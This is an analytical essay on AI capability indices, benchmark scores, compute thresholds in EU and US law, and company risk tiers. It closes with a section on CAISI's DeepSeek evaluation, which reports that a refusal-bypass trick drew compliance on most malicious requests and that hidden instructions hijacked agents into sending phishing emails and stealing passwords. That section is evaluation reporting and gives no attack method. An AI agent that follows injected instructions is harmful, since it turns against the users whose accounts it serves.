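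Stanford's 2.7% figure measures a gap in scores rather than a lag in time, and even the gap is hard to interpret because a percentage has no fixed meaning on a scale with an arbitrary zero. On a vote leaderboard where the best models have about 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. If the platform added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6%, though voters' preferences would be the same.

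A gap in points also depends on which model counts as the leader. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro is 199 points behind Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 460 behind GPT-5.5, released in April. GPT-5.5 more than doubled DeepSeek V4 Pro's distance from the leader, though DeepSeek V4 Pro was still level with GPT-5.

### Two dates for GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber capabilities, according to one evaluator using one statistical method.

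Individual benchmarks suggest an even wider range of dates. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, with a standard error of 4.5 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had dated to August 2025, scored 43.8%. On the mathematics benchmark OTIS-AIME-2025, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, too close to the 99.5% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview to tell the two models apart.

The mathematics result is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 had caught up, because nearly all the models in the comparison score close to 100% in mathematics. The result also depended on a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and the scores CAISI measured without it were 5 to 10% lower.

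Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding when the models used similar numbers of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

The overall date may be good enough for a general statement about Chinese developers. But a company defending its network against attackers who can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards should use the February date, because it would underestimate what those attackers can do if it planned around December.

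CAISI estimated that Chinese developers lagged by eight months in April and six in June, but the two assessments used different tests. The benchmark results for GLM-5.2 leave out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest domains, and add ExploitBench to the cyber tests. CAISI would have to rate both models on the same tests before anyone could read the difference as progress.

### Does capability have a vertical axis?

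The horizontal axis of an AI progress chart shows time in equal units, but critics argued in 2026 that nobody has a comparable unit for the vertical axis. A test score is an indirect measure of a skill, and that skill is an indirect measure of what people mean by capability. Scores still usually put models in the right order, since a model that does better on a good mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. They are less reliable for measuring how much better one model is than another. If one pupil gets six answers right and another gets four, it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

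Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, which is true by definition because the S-shaped curve in its formula sets the size of the steps. On that curve, raising a benchmark score from 10% to 20% takes twice as much extra capability as raising it from 50% to 60%, whereas on a straight line both would take the same amount. Since a straight line fitted Ho and colleagues' data about as well, the data aren't enough to determine which steps are equal.

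The choice of curve probably makes little difference. The critics concede that a chart of the models' ranks would look much the same as a chart of their ECI scores. Their more serious objection is that the tests change along with the models. Researchers design new benchmarks to separate current systems, and many of the benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the same period, developers were introducing reasoning models, which are especially good at such tasks.

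Part of the index's acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from the new tests. The critics calculate that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Epoch's model is supposed to separate steep benchmarks from fast progress, but it can do so only if every benchmark follows the same basic curve. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, showed no acceleration, but a set of mathematics tests and METR's time horizons did, which favours Epoch's reading. The critics suspect those measures have the same flaw.

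The dispute also affects estimates of how far one model lags behind another. At 15 points a year, a 5-point gap equals 4 months of progress. If the tests produced part of the rise from 8 to 15 points a year, the same gap represents more than 4 months of real progress. Looking up when an earlier model reached the same score avoids this problem, because whether a model matches GPT-5 doesn't depend on how the points are spaced.

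Early thermometers had a similar problem because mercury and alcohol expand in slightly different ways. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that they could use to determine which temperature steps were equal, but AI researchers have no such theory of capability.

### Hours as a natural unit

METR tries to avoid abstract points by measuring models in hours. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits this formula:

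P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and α determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is Epoch's formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR's improvement is to measure difficulty by timing people instead of estimating it from the models' results.

A model with twice the time horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable, even though hours have a true zero and a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one upgrade would be a larger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

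Counting doublings gives a more believable result. The upgrade is about 1.3 doublings, or 6 to 7 ECI points by the rough rule that applied when Epoch launched its index. Using doublings as the unit is still a judgment, but there is a good case for it. The time people need tends to grow exponentially as a task gets harder, so an exponential rise in the time horizon could reflect steady progress in ability.

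The unit also depends on whom METR times. METR's engineers completed maintenance tasks on its own software about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired, so a "five-hour task" for the outsiders would be a half-hour task for the engineers.

METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so the measure can no longer reliably rank the strongest models or show how far other models trail them. Most of the tasks are also self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a long horizon on those tasks doesn't guarantee success in other work.

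### The case for one line

Defenders of a single axis accept that AI abilities are uneven and have arrived in an unexpected order, but they argue that this matters less over a longer period. If AI systems go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, a single rising line would describe the period well, even if the systems surpassed mathematicians years before they surpassed office assistants. Defenders add that many famous examples of silly mistakes were no longer accurate once the next model appeared.

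If the change is that fast, this is a good answer for someone who wants to know where AI is heading over a decade. It is much less helpful for judging lags. Eight months is about an eighth of five years, and AI systems could overtake people on different tasks at times spread across all five years. If so, an average lag of eight months is a poor guide to when a follower will acquire a particular ability, such as finding security flaws. The five-year estimate is also a forecast, so it can't prove that a single line fits.

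### Dating the models in academic papers

Researchers have also used ECI to measure how outdated the scientific literature on AI is. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of publications from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper, they compared the tested model with the highest ECI score to the best model available at the time of testing.

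The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers for which a gap could be calculated. The frontier rose by an estimated 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the median gap amounts to a lag of about ten months. The gap also widened by about 4 points with each year of publication. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, including many papers that named the model only as "ChatGPT".

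The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of papers with a readable full text report when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if the assumed delay is zero and falls to 3.83 if it is a full year. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the median was 3.52 points, or a little over three months. Those papers may not be typical, but the ten-month figure depends heavily on the assumed delay.

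Gringras and Salahshoor then repeated the calculation with Arena's ratings and with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The median paper was behind the frontier on all three scales, and the gap was widening on all three, whichever delay they assumed. On Arena's scale the median gap was about 94 points and grew by about 29 points a year.

This agreement is reassuring, but a fairly easy test for an index. ECI and Arena ratings correlate at 0.93 across the 53 models that have both scores, and much of the audit compares old models with much newer ones. Almost any reasonable scale would put GPT-3.5 below the leading models of 2025. Gringras and Salahshoor had also planned to check other weightings of Epoch's benchmarks, but they don't report the results.

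A third finding depended on which index was used. Many papers tested a model when its developer already had a stronger one from about the same time, such as Claude 3 Sonnet when Claude 3 Opus was available. Among these papers, the median gap to the stronger model was 12.63 ECI points and about 112 Arena points, but zero on Artificial Analysis' index. Gringras and Salahshoor don't identify the reason for the difference.

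Even the ECI figure depends on how the audit selected pairs. The audit included a pair only if the stronger model had a higher ECI score, so the gap on that scale had to be positive. The two models also had to be released no more than 90 days apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which account for 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, are exactly 90 days apart in the data. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, excludes the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

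The audit also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that this share is rising. The share also rises among the papers that each of the other two scales covers, which is unsurprising because the wording of an abstract does not depend on a model's score.

The audit doesn't show that newer models would have reversed the papers' conclusions. The models tested in papers with negative conclusions were not noticeably weaker than those in papers with positive ones. To find out whether a negative result still holds, someone would have to repeat the test on a current model.

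Besides capability scores, publication delays support the claim that the literature is falling further behind. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a study by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, who mapped 11,628 records on language models in medicine and found a growing delay between the release of the newest model a paper names and the paper's publication. Because they measured this delay in calendar time, their finding doesn't assume that steps on a capability scale are equal.

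## How do laws and company policies turn a capability scale into tiers?

To turn a scale into tiers, someone has to choose a cut-off, attach a duty or permission to it, and decide which systems are above it. A difference in index scores that would otherwise hardly matter can then determine whether a company has to pay for an audit.

Suppose a law required extra safety tests for every model that scores above 143.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o1, with 142.7 points, would be exempt, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.6, would need the tests. But the 90% range of each score includes 143.5, so either model could be on the wrong side of the line. If the line were at 146 points, recalculations of the index would have moved OpenAI's o3 from exempt to covered without any change to the model.

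Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois chose a quantity that doesn't move in this way. Their main line is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. Take two models with 300 billion parameters, one trained on 5.5 trillion tokens and the other on 5.6 trillion:

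- 6 × 300 billion × 5.5 trillion = 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations
- 6 × 300 billion × 5.6 trillion = 1.008 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU sets its line at 10²⁵ operations, so only the second model is above it. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The first developer normally has none of these duties, although a user would probably never notice the effect of 2% more text. Any rule that applies to only some models will treat some near-identical models differently. How much this matters depends on how burdensome the duties are and how many dangerous models are below the line.

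### The European line and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* currently places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law therefore targets models near the top of a capability ranking and uses training compute as a proxy for their position.

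Because this is only a presumption, a developer above the line can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the line to the class, on its own initiative or after a panel of scientists alerts it. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria it must consider, which include the number of parameters, the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and autonomy. Another criterion is the number of users, with a threshold of 10,000 business users.

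The number of users measures a model's reach, and even a mediocre model can have millions. Counting users makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, since a fault in a popular model affects more people, but it also means that a model can be in the class without being highly capable. The Annex doesn't weight its criteria, so the Commission has to decide in each case how much a benchmark score matters relative to a large number of users.

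A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the Commission's criteria: at least 10²³ training operations, the ability to generate language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of tasks. The Commission concedes that some models below this threshold may qualify and some above it may not. Its guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

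The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The threshold for systemic risk was still 10²⁵ operations in the version consolidated on 27 July.

### Three American states with two lines each

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the model is still among the best. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

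New York's RAISE Act, as amended in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, have the same two lines and take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require annual independent audits. Large developers must file a disclosure statement in Illinois from 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start in 2028.

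| Law | Test of the model | Test of the company | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | None | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services, Attorney General |
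| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Emergency management agency, Attorney General, private auditors from 2028 |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is in the EU's top class but outside all three American laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all of them. That seems plausible, but the standard covers what developers must publish and report, and none of the three laws lists prohibited capabilities.

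### Why revenue is not a capability

The revenue line would separate two Californian companies that each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations if one had revenue of $490 million last year and the other had $510 million. Both would still have to publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions before releasing it, and report critical safety incidents, and neither could mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

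Only the second company has to publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers, so the smaller company has reporting duties but can't be fined under that clause for neglecting them. New York's main penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also applies only to large frontier developers.

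The two models could be equally capable, or the smaller company's model could be better. Revenue also includes money unrelated to AI, such as a parent company's sales. Because the test uses the previous calendar year, a developer can become "large" on January 1 without changing its model. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's best models before it has sold anything.

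Legislators included the revenue test in SB 53 to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", as the bill's findings put it, rather than to measure capability. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a poor guide to which are behind the frontier. The legislature seems to have known this, since it also found that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

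New York originally used a test more closely tied to the technology, classing a developer as large if it had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state replaced this with California's revenue test. The new test excludes companies that have little revenue but could have counted as large because they spend heavily on training.

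### How well does compute stand in for capability?

The preamble to the AI Act calls compute one of the relevant approximations for capability because more compute generally produces a better model if everything else stays the same. The approximation is less reliable in practice because other factors also change from one model to the next.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, but Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. GPT-4.5 used so much compute because its first stage of training, on text, was very large. For GPT-5, OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages, in which a model learns to reason through problems. If a legal threshold based on training compute fell between the two, its duties would apply to the weaker model but not the stronger one. If both models were on the same side, the reversal would do no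 harm. A threshold can therefore still work when compute puts a few models in the wrong order, as long as those mistakes don't happen close to the threshold.

*Distillation* is a more systematic problem. A developer uses a large model, or the text it produces, to train a smaller one with similar abilities, and training the smaller model takes much less compute. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the amended definition no longer mentions them. California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but doesn't mention compute used to generate training text with another model. The EU does count compute used to generate synthetic data, which should make its threshold harder to avoid through distillation.

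Training compute also leaves out what happens after training. Claude Opus 5.5 scores far higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, but both settings have the same training compute, so any compute threshold would put them in the same tier.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 could be matched in 2027 with 2.5 × 10²⁵, well below the American threshold. To keep covering models of that ability, legislators would have to lower the threshold every year. But if they want to cover only the leaders, they may have to raise it, because cheaper and faster chips allow more companies to exceed 10²⁶.

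The official texts lean towards tracking the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of danger. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold to reflect the state of the art, and its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the models in the top class may change over time. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the state's definitions so that they apply to frontier models. This is an odd way to manage danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous after better models appear, though society may have had time to prepare for it.

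### The case for compute anyway

Regulators can fairly reply to most of these objections that a developer can estimate training compute months before there is a model to test, because it plans the training run and rents or builds the computers in advance. Benchmark scores are available only at the end of this process. Even then they may be incomplete because, as the AI Act's preamble acknowledges, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

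Rules in both the EU and California can apply to a developer before it finishes training a model. In the EU, a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started training and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

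Compute does well on the first two points and less well on the third. Epoch could say only that GPT-5 "probably" used less compute than GPT-4.5, because outsiders must estimate it from indirect evidence. A regulator that can demand records is better placed, but it still depends on the developer's bookkeeping.

The reply is most convincing if compute is a first filter that decides who has to run the expensive tests. For such a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than catching some harmless ones. The EU's design is safer in this respect because the Commission can add a model that falls below the compute threshold. The laws in California and New York have no such procedure for a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

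### Capability tiers that companies write themselves

A developer above both American cut-offs sets its own capability thresholds. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to describe the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". New York and Illinois use almost the same words. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

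The auditors in Illinois will check whether a company has complied with these requirements and may recommend improvements if it hasn't. The audit clause doesn't require them to judge whether the company's threshold for a risk such as biological weapons is set at the right level.

Companies wrote such frameworks before any of these laws. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a single scale of *AI Safety Levels*, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help beyond what a search engine could. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or if it showed a low level of autonomous ability. Anthropic left the higher levels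 to be defined later.

The "or" in ASL-3 shows how the ladder combined different dangers. The Intelligence Index averages its tests, so a weak result lowers the total. On Anthropic's ladder, the most dangerous ability alone could determine the level:

overall level = highest level reached for any danger

Setting the level by a model's most dangerous capability is sensible for safety, because being poor at hacking doesn't make a model less useful for building a biological weapon. But the level alone didn't show which danger had raised it. Two ASL-3 models could need quite different safeguards, one because of its knowledge of biology and the other because it could act on its own.

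Evaluators often can't tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said it had not established that the model needed them but could no longer rule this out. A model may therefore be placed in a higher tier because it has the relevant capabilities or because its developer couldn't rule them out.

Anthropic now uses separate thresholds for separate dangers. It has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not crossed CB-2. Because there is no score to compare with the threshold, experts have to decide close cases like this one by judging whether the help they observed amounts to what the threshold describes,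 and other experts could reasonably disagree.

### What "Critical" means for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

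OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, because such a model could do serious harm before any customer has used it. An internal safety group advises on the rating, and the company's leadership decides.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September it classified the model at that level, which it had never done for any of its models. Governments and customers can use the classification to see which danger to prepare for, and OpenAI can use it to decide where to put its safeguards. The company restricted Astra's hacking abilities without having to withhold its help with essays or accounts.

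An overall tier would have hidden this information. For example, Astra's two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both Critical in cybersecurity, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is High in AI self-improvement. If OpenAI gave each model the highest tier it reaches in any domain, both would be rated Critical, and anyone worried about AI systems that speed up AI research would not learn that the two differ in that domain.

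A general index would also have been a poor warning. GPT-6 Astra ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index, which gave no reason to single it out. OpenAI's tiers don't show whether Astra was more dangerous at hacking than Fable 5.1, because they apply only to OpenAI's models. Anthropic has its own thresholds, worded differently, and there is no table for converting between the two companies' levels.

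A threshold for one domain is still a summary, because a model can be uneven within that domain, as Kimi K3 was in cybersecurity. OpenAI's definition deals with this by joining two abilities with "or", so a model needs only one of them. It would put a model that excels only at finding flaws in the same tier as one that excels only at planning attacks.

### A ladder without duties

Some researchers have proposed levels for a different purpose, to describe how far AI has come. The best-known example is *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term people use for anything from a versatile chatbot to a machine that can do every job. The paper aims to replace arguments about whether a system "is AGI" with a statement of how many things the system can do and how well it does them.

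Their ladder compares systems with people. The examples are the researchers' own, from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
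| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold | None yet |

Level 0 is for software without AI, such as calculators. The second axis, *generality*, separates systems for one task or a small set of tasks from those for a wide range of mental work, including learning new skills. Without this axis, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, would seem more capable overall than ChatGPT because its performance is four levels higher, even though it can't write a letter.

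The cut-offs are easier to interpret than points on an index, because "better than 90% of skilled adults" has a meaning outside the scale. But a general system has to reach a level on *most* tasks, and the researchers don't list the tasks. If there were ten, a system at the 95th percentile on six and the 20th on the other four would be an Expert, because it passes the 90th percentile on most of them. A system at the 85th percentile on all ten would be only Competent, though most employers would probably prefer it. Choosing the tasks raises the same difficulty as choosing benchmarks for an index, and the rule about "most" tasks is implicitly a choice of weights.

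Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale with six steps: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert, and independent agent. Greater capability makes the higher steps possible but not necessary. A hospital could use a very capable model only to suggest diagnoses for a doctor to check, while a careless company might let a much weaker one make payments unsupervised. The weaker model could easily do more damage, and its performance level would not indicate this, because the company chose how much freedom to give it.

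## How do judgements about developers enter a capability ranking?

Whoever builds a capability ranking has to decide which tasks count, how much weight to give each one and how much error to accept. Test results can't settle these questions, which depend on what the builder considers important. Judgements about developers often enter later, when someone sorts the models by country or takes a high rank as a sign that a company is trustworthy.

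### Values in the choice of tasks and standards

*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares machine-learning benchmarks with IQ tests. It calls intelligence a *thick concept*, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. "Open-minded", for example, describes how people react to new evidence and also praises them for it. A ranking by intelligence likewise combines facts about what systems did with a judgement about which did better.

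Psychologists have defended IQ tests by showing that the scores predict health, education and success at work, which they picked because people care about them. The builder of an AI benchmark also has to decide which performance outside the test a score should predict, and there are far too many candidates to include. Some psychologists hoped to avoid such choices by defining intelligence as *g*, the general factor in test scores. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that a general factor doesn't settle which narrower abilities matter or what anyone should use the scores for.

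How much error to accept is also partly a question of values. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. That judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

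A small calculation makes the argument precise. Suppose an evaluator believes that a model is dangerous with probability p, a false alarm would cost F, and a missed danger would cost M. Treating the model as dangerous has the lower expected cost if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator should act when the probability of danger is above 50%. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, a probability of 1% is enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards to a model because they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability, which makes sense only if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

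The argument applies to ordinary ranks too. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini is slightly smaller than the margin of error on the gap. But if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability that DeepSeek's model is really ahead is about 97%. A company choosing between the two could sensibly act on that, since a wrong choice would do it little harm, but an official who wanted to base a trade restriction on the order would need more certainty.

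In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to decisions that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists disagreed about which rat livers contained tumours, and counting the unclear cases as tumours would make the chemicals look more dangerous. An AI evaluator faces a similar decision when a model completes every step of a hacking task except the last. If the evaluator counts this as a failure, the model will look less capable and less dangerous.

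Weighting is an example of what the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call *commensuration*, the conversion of different qualities into one common measure. Once two qualities share a measure, a gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. In the Intelligence Index, coding has a weight of 25% and not inventing false answers has 5%, so a one-point gain in coding offsets a five-point loss in the other. A software company might accept that trade-off, but a hospital probably wouldn't.

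A benchmark can also influence which systems developers build. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li give the example of GLUE, an older language benchmark in which seven of the eight tasks required a model to match sequences of text. They ask how much this helped transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, displace approaches that might have done better on other aspects of language. Nobody knows, because researchers put much less money and effort into the alternatives.

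### The reply: disclose the choices and state the purpose

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will face the consequences. By this reasoning, an evaluator should publish each score with its margin of error and let buyers and governments apply their own standards of proof.

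Rudner had already argued that stating a probability means accepting the claim that it is correct. This is true of AI rankings, where the margin depends on the statistical model. Jeffrey's advice is still useful in practice, because readers who see a margin can apply a stricter or looser standard than the evaluator's.

Evaluators can also disclose their choice of tasks and settle it before they see any results. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li praise the developers of HELM, a benchmark for language models, for disclosing their choice. The developers chose tasks to represent socially important uses, described the choice as contested and listed what was missing.

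Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also allow for neutrality. They think values should guide researchers' choice of tasks and standards, but that researchers should then judge how well a system does on evidence alone. For example, CAISI's main hacking benchmark is based on 285 challenges, and whether one model solves more of them than another is a matter of fact, regardless of who chose them or why.

This seems right, and it means that a ranking can be accurate relative to a stated purpose. But "intelligence" and "general capability" are not purposes. If a ranking is for "answering customers' questions about their bank accounts", readers can judge whether its tasks and weights are suitable. They have very little basis for judging a ranking of general capability, even if its builder publishes every weight.

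### India's Sarvam models

Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, builds models for Indian languages. In August 2026 its best model, Sarvam 105B, scored 11.9 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 63.1 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Business Today (2026) reported that 171 of the 257 models on sale scored higher than Sarvam 105B. When the magazine ranked countries by their best model, India came ninth of eleven.

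The nine tests in the index measured coding, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and the ability to work independently, and none was in an Indian language. The score therefore doesn't show whether Sarvam 105B can understand a complaint in Bhojpuri or answer a pension query in Tamil, the kind of work the company designed it for.

Adding an Indian-language test would not bring Sarvam 105B anywhere near the top of a general index. Suppose it beat Opus 5 by 20 points on such a test. It trails by 51.2 points on the existing nine, so the new test would need a weight w for which

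20w = 51.2(1 − w)

The result is about 72%. An index with that weighting would in effect be a ranking for Indian languages, and it would be more useful to an Indian pension office than the Intelligence Index is. Opus 5 might come first in that ranking too, because large general models are often good at languages their developers didn't focus on, but we can't tell from the existing index.

Business Today also calculated that India is about two years behind, because OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first model to score more than 11.9. This places Sarvam 105B at a 2024 level on the nine tested skills, but the comparison doesn't show how its Tamil compares with o1-preview's.

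The score also excludes price. A batch of work that cost $10 with Opus 5 cost about seven cents with Sarvam 105B. A public office with millions of simple queries might prefer the cheaper model even if it made somewhat more mistakes, as long as someone corrected the serious ones.

The rank also has a technical problem. Artificial Analysis marked Sarvam's scores as estimates because the models had not been through all of the tests. Business Today considers the rank reliable and the exact score uncertain. That seems fair for the comparison with Opus 5, but less so for comparisons with models only a few points away.

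### When one competitor's government sets the test

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its instructions are to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and any "malign foreign influence" that comes with using adversaries' models. Its parent organisation, NIST, also works to advance American leadership in AI, so CAISI is measuring a competition that its own government wants to win.

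In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The announcement mixed test results with political labels and conclusions:

| Statement | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark | Measured | Solved tasks |
| With a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, American models 8% | Measured | Responses to test requests |
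| DeepSeek is "adversary AI" | Framing | US government policy |
| "Relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" | Inferred | Tests of one Chinese company's models |

The last statement, by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, goes much further than the evidence. CAISI had tested no French, Korean or Indian models, so its results couldn't show that foreign AI in general is dangerous.

A buyer would have much better grounds for a narrower conclusion, that DeepSeek had done less than the American developers to protect its models, or had been less successful. CAISI tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent by hiding malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole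 users' passwords. These results don't show what the company intended, and they don't automatically apply to later models or to other Chinese companies.

CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese Communist Party. This measure is useful for a newspaper or school considering a Chinese model, but it tests for only one government's influence. A Chinese institute could use the same method to count how often American models repeat misleading claims by the US government.

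Results can also vary a lot between models from the same country. CAISI found in late 2025 that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, similar to one of DeepSeek's models, but with only 7% when asked in English.

### How grouping changes the headline

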